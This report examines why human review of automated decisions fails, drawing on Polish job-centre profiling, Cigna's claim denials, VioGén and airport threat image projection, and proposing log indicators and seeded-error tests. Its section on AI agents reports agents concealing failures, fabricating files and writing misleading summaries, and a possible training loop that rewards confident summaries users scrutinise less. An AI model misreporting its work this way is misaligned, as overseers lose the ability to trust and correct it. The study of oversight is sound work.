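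The formula used 24 items of data. Eight, such as age, sex and education, came from the job centre's records. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview by matching the person's answers to a list of options. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, 2% to 5% of people went into the first profile, for those closest to finding work, and about two-thirds went into the second, which offered the most help. Around 30% went into the third, for those facing serious difficulties. People in this profile could not use the job centres' regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them rarely existed. Nobody had a right to appeal against their profile.

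Counsellors could change the computer's answer. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but that they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. Many counsellors therefore knew that the override worked but used it very rarely.

Lack of time was one reason, as there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor in 2014. One understaffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes per interview, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions.

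Counsellors also avoided changing profiles because they had to type a justification, which took time and could attract the ministry's scrutiny. The software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

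Accepting a wrong profile, by contrast, probably carried little risk for counsellors. Job seekers had no right of appeal and often did not know what was happening. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the counsellor had started the questions without any explanation, and this job seeker did not know which profile had resulted. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the person answering it, to prevent cheating. It also refused to disclose the scoring rules until a court ruled against it in 2016. In the formula for the reviewer's own interests, *k* was high and *A* was low.

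The low override rate is worrying because there are strong reasons to doubt that the profiles were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the system failed basic methodological standards. The data were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. Poland's Supreme Audit Office also found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

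The staff accepted the profiles despite doubting them. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) likewise found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, which it attributes partly to policy and working conditions. Automation bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and warning these counsellors that algorithms make mistakes would have told them something they already believed.

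The figure of 0.58% understates how much influence the counsellors had, because they could change the result without overriding it, and the software did not record such changes as disagreement. The list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, for example. When someone was homeless, some counsellors ticked the nearest option, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Others asked further questions until they found a problem that was on the list. Still others made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

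These workarounds did not necessarily help job seekers, since the third profile left most people with no help. The official training material told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a job seeker's attitude and answers. It did not present the override mainly as a way to protect job seekers, and it directed counsellors' suspicion at them rather than at the algorithm.

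Poland's experience does not show how much each pressure mattered, because no experiment gave some counsellors more time and others more authority. AlgorithmWatch also reports that practice differed between offices. In many areas the computer's answer was effectively final, while elsewhere staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment. A national override rate can obscure this difference. The government decided to scrap the system after criticism from campaigners and official bodies and a 2018 Constitutional Court ruling that its legal basis was defective, not because of the low override rate.

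### Targets and the employer's interests

When an employer rewards reviewers for the number of cases they close, the time an override takes counts against them. At 21 seconds per case, one six-minute review takes as long as 17 cases. A conscientious reviewer will look unproductive next to a colleague who approves everything. A cruder version of this problem occurred under Australia's Robodebt scheme, where targets put the volume of welfare-debt notices ahead of their accuracy.

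Targets can also cancel the benefit of a correct review. Polish job centres that scored better on performance indicators received extra money, which they could pass on to staff as bonuses. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how this encouraged counsellors to offer the scarce training and subsidies to people who seemed most likely to find work anyway. A person whom a counsellor had correctly moved into the second profile could still receive no training or subsidy.

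Reviewers may not need a target to work out what their employer wants. The best evidence comes from a 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Gaudeul and colleagues ran experiments with 1,400 professionals who make hiring and lending decisions, and added interviews and workshops. Some of the professionals saw an AI system's recommendations, and others decided without them. The researchers used two systems and had designed only one of them to reduce bias.

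According to the EDPS, the professionals followed the fairer system no more readily than the other one. If human review corrects bias, they should have favored the fairer system. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

The first result means that reviewers did not filter out unfair advice while letting fair advice through. It does not prove blind obedience, because people who ignored both systems equally would also show no preference for the fair one. To the extent that reviewers followed the AI, applicants' outcomes depended on which system the employer had chosen.

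There are at least two possible explanations. A loan officer who sees one application at a time may be unable to tell that a system treats a group unfairly. Or the officer may notice and decide that the bank would rather have the profit. The finding about company interests supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. It also suggests that abolishing targets may not fix the problem, because staff can respond to an interest that nobody has written down.

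The Polish counsellors disliked the system but mostly left its answers unchanged because disagreeing was slow and risky. The professionals in the JRC study, by contrast, seem to have shared, or at least adopted, their employer's priorities. More time and a safer way to override the system might have changed what the counsellors did. There is less reason to expect the same of the professionals, who would also need to believe that their employer wanted fair decisions even when those cost it money.

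### Approving an AI agent's actions

Users of AI agents face similar pressures, often within a single afternoon. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts and observes the result. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and can pause for a person's approval. The reviewer therefore faces a long series of small decisions instead of one recommendation.

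Unlike a decision on a single benefit claim, a long series of agent actions gives mistakes a chance to accumulate. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a job, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The job will probably contain a mistake, but each action the user is asked to approve is almost certainly fine, so a sensible user would need a strong clue before refusing one. If the user catches one wrong action in ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls only to 59%.

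Spending one minute on each of the 200 prompts would take three hours and 20 minutes, which might be more time than the agent saved. The reviewer would still approve some harmful sequences, because each step looks harmless by itself. An agent might open a claimant's medical file, draft a letter and send it to the address on record, and no single prompt would show that the address belongs to a former partner.

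Users who face many approval prompts usually develop approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites early findings that people who supervise coding agents mostly rely on fast, automatic judgement and do not easily switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Because an important prompt looks like all the others, users also don't know when they need to make that switch.

#### Relying on the agent's own account

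Users could in principle check what an agent did by reading its complete record, which contains its written reasoning, tool choices, instructions to those tools, changes of plan and output. But an agent generates this record faster than a person can read it, so users turn to its plan or summary instead. One study cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* found that experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

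An AI system's own summary is a poor way to check its work. The same paper cites research in which agents concealed failures by reporting unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they could not reach, or fabricating files. An agent's written reasoning may also not reflect what drove its actions.

Suppose DWP gave its employee an agent to gather evidence on the cleaner's request. The agent tries to search a database of tenancies, but the connection fails, and its summary reads "no tenancy agreement found". This is literally true, but it suggests that the agent searched the database, and the employee declines the request. In the earlier version of this example, the employee at least knew there was a database they couldn't open.

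#### The user's double role

The DWP employee checks somebody else's request and gains nothing from approving it, whereas an AI agent's user has usually asked for the work and is waiting for it. Every refusal delays the code the user wants finished or the trip they want booked, so the user in effect sets their own throughput target.

The user also has to do several jobs at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes users pursuing their own goal while authorising the agent's actions, judging whether its choices are accurate and anticipating what might follow. An employer can separate these roles by having someone who does not benefit from the result approve the actions. But that person would know less about the job and need more time for each decision, so the problem of capacity would return.

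People might get better at reviewing an agent's actions with practice, as they did at using search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies to this objection that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot learn, and they may well learn where a particular agent tends to fail if its mistakes come to light quickly.

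Much of the evidence on agent oversight comes from programming. Reid and colleagues call software the exception, because a computer can check the output and errors surface quickly. Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified person to assess it. An agent that prepares benefit decisions is closer to the legal case, so its users would get less help from automated tests and fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. Programmers' experience may therefore make agent oversight look easier than it will be elsewhere.

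Running many agents also multiplies the prompts. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of systems in which agents work together. Adding agents can increase *N* in the capacity formula overnight, while recruiting and training reviewers takes months.

### Could tired approvals make agents harder to oversee?

Approval fatigue lets bad actions through, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that it could also make the next version of the agent harder to oversee. Tired users approve whatever looks convincing, and developers count those approvals as success. Training then favours agents that produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which users scrutinise less and approve even more readily. This can happen without the agent or the developer intending it, if the developer optimises for approval instead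 of for correct actions that somebody has properly checked.

The paper calls this a "potential" feedback loop, which is the right word. Some links have much better support than others.

| Link in the loop | Evidence cited in the paper |
|---|---|
| Repeated approvals reduce the user's scrutiny. | Moderate. Users of agents report it, and research on other kinds of automation points the same way. |
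| Less attentive users approve what looks convincing. | Moderate. Studies of chatbots found that people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. |
| Developers treat approval as success. | Partial. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by completion and disapproval rates. This does not establish that they train agents on approvals from tired users. |
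| Training then produces agents that invite less scrutiny. | Indirect. Users prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, so training on their preferences could reward flattery. The evidence does not come from agents trained on approval prompts. |
| The new outputs reduce scrutiny further. | Indirect. Explanations can increase misplaced trust, but this is not evidence of a decline from one version of an agent to the next. |

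The first two links are enough to cause an oversight breakdown in a single deployment, even without the rest of the loop. The third is the one to investigate first, because developers already know, and could disclose, whether approvals from real users enter their training data and whether they give a two-second approval the same weight as one that followed a long inspection.

The fourth link would be harder to establish. The paper suggests tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. A correlation would be worth knowing, but it would not prove that training had caused it. Users tend to be more tired late in a long session, when an agent may also have more work to summarise. A better test would train two copies of an agent, one on all approvals and the other only on approvals that an independent reviewer had confirmed, and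 compare how many planted errors users caught with each.

The loop may also be weaker than it first appears, because developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. The paper reasonably treats this shift as a further reason not to rely on human feedback to correct agents, but the shift also means that fewer approvals from tired reviewers enter training. The loop would then depend on whether the AI systems giving the feedback had themselves learned to prefer whatever people approve.

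## What decision logs reveal about the quality of review

Heavy workloads, disincentives to override the system and approval fatigue all leave traces in the records of individual reviews. An organisation that handles its cases on a computer probably keeps some of these records already, so they are the easiest place to look for an oversight breakdown. The records can almost prove that nobody reviewed a case properly, but they are much weaker evidence of a proper review.

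### What to log

A good log allows an investigator to reconstruct a review months later without relying on the reviewer's memory. For the cleaner's request, it should contain:

- the referral exactly as the employee saw it, plus the risk score they did not see and the version of the model that produced it
- the documents the employee opened, and any they tried to open but couldn't
- the time they spent actively working on the file
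- their decision to pay or decline
- their reason, in enough detail to check, such as "no tenancy agreement on file"
- any later correction, with its date and cause.

One missing entry can make the others misleading. Without a record of failed attempts to open documents, an employee who was locked out of the tenancy database looks the same as one who never tried to use it. Without the model version, nobody can tell whether a jump in overrides followed a software update. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* also counts complaints and workflow changes among the entries a log needs. It cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which recommends keeping statistics on overrides and documenting exceptions and escalations.

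When a decision isn't urgent, the log can also include the reviewer's answer before seeing the AI's. The EDPS suggests this as a way to detect automation bias. In the heart-sound trial, researchers compared physicians' answers before and after they saw the AI's, and found that physicians were abandoning correct answers. From the final decisions alone, the researchers could have learned only that those physicians agreed with the AI.

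An AI agent's log needs to include both the actions the agent took and the summary its user approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends comparing the two. The comparison would show, for example, that an agent had reported "no tenancy agreement found" after its database search failed.

### Five indicators and their innocent explanations

The same paper proposes tracking how review time, overrides and requests for evidence change as the work gets harder or goes on longer. The table adds the agreement rate and comparisons between reviewers.

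| Indicator | Pattern that suggests breakdown | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Reviewers accept nearly every output. | The AI is nearly always right. |
| Review time | Reviews get shorter while approvals hold steady, or hard cases take no longer than easy ones. | Reviewers have gained experience, or a better screen layout saves them time. |
| Evidence-seeking | Reviewers open no more documents when the stakes are high. | The first screen already contains what they need. |
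| Variation between reviewers | One reviewer overrides far less often than colleagues. | That reviewer gets easier cases, or the difference is chance. |
| Change over a shift or over months | Overrides become rarer. | The hard cases come first in the queue, or the AI has improved. |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and does not test how well any of these patterns predicts missed errors. The patterns are reasons to investigate, but none is enough to find a reviewer at fault.

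### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

The agreement rate is the easiest indicator to calculate and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100, so both have an agreement rate of 90%. One reviews carefully and overrides 80 wrong recommendations and 20 correct ones. The other picks 100 cases at random without reading them, and so on average overrides 10 wrong recommendations and 90 correct ones.

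| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | – |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% | – |
| False override rate | 2.2% | 10% | – |
| Wrong outputs left in place | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Correct outputs made wrong | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 40 | 180 | 100 |

The careful reviewer removes 60 errors and the random reviewer adds 80, but their agreement rates are identical. A third reviewer who approved everything would look worse than the random reviewer if judged by agreement rate, but would do less damage because they would add no errors.

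An ordinary log records how many outputs a reviewer overrode, but not how many of those outputs were wrong. Review helps only when it corrects more outputs than it spoils, so more than half of a reviewer's overrides have to be right. A manager can test this by having an expert recheck a random sample of the reviewer's overrides, without knowing how often the AI is wrong. The test works only for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one.

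Rechecking overrides can't reveal how many errors the reviewer missed. Someone who correctly overrides two outputs in 1,000 would pass the test while leaving 98 errors. The expert also needs to recheck some accepted outputs. In a sample of 100 accepted outputs from each reviewer, the expert should find about two errors for the careful reviewer and ten for the random one.

#### The 95% agreement rate in VioGén

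Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers are exercising their own judgement.

The caution is justified, because a 95% agreement rate is compatible with both very good and very bad oversight. In 1,000 assessments, officers would have overridden the recommendation 50 times. If VioGén was wrong in 50 of the 1,000, the officers might have caught every error or none. If it was wrong in 200, they caught at most a quarter of the errors, because each correction requires an override. The agreement rate therefore limits the share of errors officers could have caught, but calculating that limit requires knowing the tool's error rate.

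It would also help to know how often officers would have reached the same rating without the tool. If the answer is 95%, there is no sign that they deferred to it. If it is 70%, the tool changed their minds in about a quarter of cases, for better or worse. The log should also separate overrides that raise a risk rating from those that lower it, since wrongly raising a rating wastes police time and wrongly lowering one may leave a victim without protection.

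### Review time and Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Review time is most informative when it is too short for a real review. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system the American health insurer Cigna uses to check claims for some tests and treatments. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those that justify the procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

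At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 claims took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Former employees said that doctors signed refusals in batches, and one recalled, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The average therefore does not mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

An average can also combine a few long reviews with many instant ones, but the total time spent limits the number of long ones. Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. If each PxDx claim also needed four minutes, 100 hours would cover 1,500 claims, or 0.5% of the total.

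Even without the timings, the number of claims limits how long each review could have taken. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone who worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds for each.

#### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. In a longer statement, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost procedures. Cigna says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It says the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a different diagnosis code or appeal. It also says its medical directors have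 no incentive to refuse claims.

Much of this may be true, but it does not show how carefully the doctors reviewed claims. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little, since a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple rule as easily as that of a complicated model. The 94% figure covers claims the software paid, while the doctors were responsible for the other 6%. Nearly all of those refusals may have been correct, in which case the speed harmed few people.

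But Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. If the 1.2-second average is right, they cannot have considered most of those claims individually. Cigna could argue that the matching software is accurate enough to work alone, but then it should not count the doctor's signature as a safeguard.

Later corrections would not show how many refusals were wrong either. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal, so the log would show few corrections even if many refusals were wrong.

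#### The litigation

In a proposed class action in California, patients accuse Cigna of refusing thousands of insurance claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In March 2025 the court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and all claims by three of the six named plaintiffs. It let the other three continue to seek different remedies under federal benefits law and California's unfair competition law. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

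The California court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. Another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two. Twelve days later, in a *Joint Stipulation and Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the judge for slightly more time. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed timetable, the two sides will argue until March 2027 about whether the case can go ahead on behalf of other policyholders. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

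#### When reviews are plausibly long

Few logs will show review times as short as 1.2 seconds. When the times are believable, it is more useful to compare them with the difficulty of each case. An employee who spends 40 seconds on both a two-page file and a thirty-page file is probably not reading the long one, though they may have learned that only one of its thirty pages matters.

To estimate how difficult a case is, the organisation can count the documents in it or time experienced staff on similar cases without the AI. It should compare median review times instead of averages, because a file left open over lunch can make a hurried reviewer look thorough. Logs may also omit work done outside the software, such as phone calls.

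### Evidence-seeking, differences between reviewers and change over time

Records of which documents a reviewer opened, like records of review time, can show that a review was inadequate but not that it was sound. If the tenancy agreement would have settled the cleaner's case and the employee never opened it, they did not properly review her request, but opening it would not prove that they had read it. Even reviewers who do check can miss an error, as they often did in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

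*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The proposal is new but makes sense, because a reviewer who is thinking about consequences should look harder at a refusal that could leave someone without rent money than at a £20 adjustment.

Comparing reviewers is fair only if they get similar cases, which an organisation can arrange by assigning cases at random. It also requires many cases. Suppose reviewers should override 5% of outputs. In 20 cases, a good reviewer has a 36% chance of overriding nothing. In 100 cases, the chance falls to 0.6%, and a reviewer with no overrides deserves a closer look. With 50 reviewers, though, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one good reviewer will have no overrides in 100 cases.

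Similar override rates among reviewers don't guarantee good review either, because a whole office can have the same bad habits. Comparing Polish counsellors with each other, for example, would have missed their shared reluctance to override.

Changes over time are ambiguous because a better AI and a worse reviewer both produce fewer overrides. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of 10,000 cases, and reviewers have a catch rate of 70% and a false override rate of 1%. They override 7.9% of outputs and miss 300 errors. A year later, they override only about 4.4%. This could have happened in either of two ways:

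| | AI's error rate | Catch rate | Overrides | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 70% | 7.9% | 300 |
| A year later, if the AI improved | 5% | 70% | 4.45% | 150 |
| A year later, if the reviewers got worse | 10% | 35% | 4.4% | 650 |

The override rate is almost the same whether the number of missed errors has halved or more than doubled. To tell which has happened, someone has to measure independently how often the AI is wrong.

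A decline in overrides within a single shift is easier to interpret, because the AI rarely improves in a few hours. If the software also presents cases in random order, hard cases should be as common at 4 p.m. as at 9 a.m. A persistent afternoon drop in overrides is then good evidence that reviewers are tired or hurrying to finish their quota.

### Practical barriers to monitoring

Few organisations could calculate all this now. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists the difficulties that practitioners face, drawn from three workshops and 87 papers. It mainly covers generative AI and does not measure how common each difficulty is. Most of the difficulties also apply to reviewers of benefit claims.

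Scattered records make a review hard to reconstruct. The cleaner's risk score may be in one system, her documents in another and her appeal in a third. Unless all three use the same case number and compatible timestamps, nobody can work out what the employee had seen when making the decision. If the organisation bought its AI from a provider, the provider may hold some of the logs, and privacy rules or contracts may prevent it from sharing them.

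Missing correct answers are harder to make up for. Rao and colleagues cite research noting that these are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. Behavioural indicators are attractive partly because they are available immediately, but this encourages what workshop participants called the streetlight effect, in which people search where the data are easy to find. For example, a deployer can have years of click counts and still not know how many honest claimants it has refused.

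Participants also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Without a baseline from before deployment, or at least from the AI's first months in use, a manager who sees an average review time of 90 seconds can't tell whether reviews used to take six minutes. Alarm thresholds depend on the harm at stake and on who has the authority to respond. One participant complained that the plan for responding to an anomaly found by monitoring was unclear.

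Cost and staffing are further barriers. Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of an insurer whose weekly output rises from 1,000 decisions to 5,000 while its review team stays the same size. If the team audits 100 decisions a week, its coverage falls from 10% to 2%. Computers can calculate the indicators for every case, which may help the team choose which 100 to examine.

Some of the necessary data may already exist. Rao and colleagues list the underuse of telemetry, the data that software automatically collects about its own use, as a gap in current practice. They also found that workshop participants gave more attention to how people interact with AI systems than the subject gets in the published literature, and they suggest it may be underexplored.

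### Surveillance and gaming

To measure oversight this closely, an employer has to record what its reviewers open, how long they take and how often they disagree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance.

The 1.2-second figure came from Cigna's internal spreadsheets, and the company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna therefore had data that suggested a lack of review, but circulated it as a measure of speed.

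Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, also alleges that the company used review speed to help determine raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna denied using the scores to track individual doctors. It called the dashboard inaccurate and said it was "reassessing its use", according to the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2024), which quotes ProPublica. If Day is right, Cigna used a log that could have protected patients in a way that made the doctors' reviews worse.

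Limiting who sees the data and how they may use it is a better compromise than refusing to collect it, which would protect reviewers' privacy but leave the cleaner with no way to show that nobody had read her file. Line managers could receive figures for whole teams, while someone outside the management chain holds the names. The employer could promise in writing not to use the figures for pay or discipline, and delete them after a fixed period. Reviewers should be able to see and correct their own records, for instance to add a phone call that the software missed.

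When the figures look bad, the investigation should start with the workload and the software. The EDPS makes this point about a controller who misses an alert, saying it is useful to ask why the system had let so many unmanaged alerts build up. Keeping names from managers makes it slower to help or remove a reviewer who has stopped reading, so the employer could agree in advance on when the data holder may reveal a name.

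Even reviewers who accept the monitoring may learn to satisfy it without doing better reviews. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being useful once people are under pressure to score well on it. A minimum review time encourages staff to leave files open while they do something else. If the employer counts opened documents, staff can open each one and close it without reading it. A target of 10% overrides is worse, because the reviewer who overrides at random meets it while adding 80 errors per 1,000 cases.

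Setting no targets for these indicators removes much of the reason to game them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* goes further and recommends rewarding good oversight and abolishing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. It also acknowledges that more work is needed on how best to monitor reviewers given these risks.

Reviewers find it harder to game several indicators together, because they have to fake a consistent pattern of times, documents and reasons. Written reasons used to take the most work to fake, but a reviewer can now ask a chatbot to write them. Seeded errors are harder to game, as long as reviewers can't tell them from real cases, because the only way to score well is to catch the error.

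## Testing reviewers with known errors and blind second decisions

To find out how many errors a reviewer misses, an organisation can plant some outputs it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewer overrides. An ordinary log can't show missed errors. The organisation can also ask a second person to decide some real cases without seeing the AI's answer, and investigate the cases where the two decisions differ. Both methods take staff time, but they measure the share of errors caught far more directly than review times or click counts do.

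### Running a seeded-error test

Suppose DWP wanted to know how often its employees catch wrongful flags like the cleaner's. It could run a test in six steps.

1. Choose realistic errors. The best source is mistakes the AI has really made, such as old requests from honest people who had just moved house. A file with an impossible date of birth tests only whether anyone is awake.
2. Establish the right answer. Two or more experienced people decide each file independently, and also confirm that a reviewer could reach the answer from the documents available. If the only proof of honesty is in a database the employee can't open, a wrong decision says nothing about the employee.
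3. Insert the files into the ordinary queue unannounced, along with some whose outputs are known to be correct. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. DWP already mixes control cases with its high-risk referrals, so it probably has much of the machinery. Those control cases lack only a known right answer.
4. Stop the planted files from taking effect. Whatever the reviewer decides, the software holds back the payment, the refusal letter and any mark on a claimant's record.
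5. Score both kinds of file. The wrong outputs give the catch rate, and the correct ones give the false override rate.
6. Give feedback. The reviewer soon learns which errors they missed and which document would have revealed them.

When a system acts unless the reviewer stops it, a planted error has to run its course until the reviewer steps in, and the score should include how long they took. For AI agents, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls planted errors "canaries" and suggests that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The agent's harness has to intercept the planted action, so that no money moves if a tired user approves a payment to the wrong account.

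In *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a similar option for organisations to consider, "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also expects a written test plan that sets out the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. A written target makes it harder for a manager to see a catch rate of 50% and then decide that it is good enough.

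### Fake bombs in airport X-rays

Airports have run seeded-error tests, known as threat image projection, for at least two decades. Software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was fake, the screener has to examine the bag again without the inserted image, so that the test doesn't let a bag through unchecked.

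Projection gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. It also makes threats less rare, which should make screeners more willing to act on a suspicion. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 review by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that managers in the United States had to check the scores every month and send anyone below a target for further training. European Union rules also require screeners with low scores to pass a test before they return to work.

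The best evidence that the scores predict how well screeners find real prohibited items comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were almost 50% higher.

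The scores still overstate the performance of the screeners, who found 79% of the smuggled items but a larger share of the projected ones. One reason may be that many projected images look wrong, so screeners could learn to spot badly inserted images instead of threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose belongings in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag.

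It is less clear that projection makes screeners better at their job. The EDPS recommends it as a model for overseeing automated decisions and says its unpredictability prevents complacency. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but each machine type drew on a library of only about 1,000 images. The airport said it replaced at least a tenth of them every year, but many could still have stayed in use long enough for screeners to recognise them. Experience, training and recruitment could also explain the rise. The study had no comparison group working without projection, so it can't separate these explanations from an effect of projection itself.

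Projection may even cause screeners to miss real threats. If they only ever see fake bombs, they may relax once the machine indicates that a suspicious item isn't a projected image. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests as well. American airports used both methods at the time of the 2016 review, with role players carrying prohibited items through checkpoints about 6,500 times a year.

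A sound test achieves little if nobody collects the results. GAO found that some American airports had not sent their projection scores to the national database, although policy required it. This limited the government's ability to use the scores to improve training. The Transportation Security Administration, which employs the screeners, issued new procedures in October 2016.

### Reluctance to override and failure to spot errors

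Suppose a seeded-error test shows that a reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50%. The reviewer may have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or may see the problems as clearly as before but want much stronger evidence before overriding the system. More training might help in the first case, but probably not in the second.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these possibilities by using the false override rate as well. Let *H* be the catch rate and *F* the false override rate. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, or ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, is

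*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and the *response threshold*, or reluctance to override, is

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A reviewer who overrides correct and wrong outputs equally often has a sensitivity of zero. A threshold of zero means the share of wrong outputs the reviewer accepts equals the share of correct outputs they override, and a positive threshold means they lean towards accepting outputs.

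| | Catch rate | False override rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if the reviewer has become reluctant | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Later, if discrimination has fallen | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

A reluctant reviewer can still tell the AI's correct decisions from its wrong ones almost as well as before, but now overrides fewer of both. We would expect this if a manager had started to question every override, as at some Polish job centres. A reviewer who has become worse at telling correct decisions from wrong ones makes as many false overrides as before and catches fewer errors. This reviewer may be tired or out of practice, or a software update may have made the AI's mistakes harder to spot.

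The threshold also rises in the last row, from 0.22 to 0.64, although the reviewer has not become stricter about what counts as suspicious. The formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between two bell curves, one for how suspicious correct outputs look and one for how suspicious wrong outputs look. When wrong outputs start to look more like correct ones, the midpoint moves, so the measured threshold changes even if the reviewer applies the same standard as before. It is therefore safer to check sensitivity first, and to read a change in the threshold as reluctance only if sensitivity has held steady.

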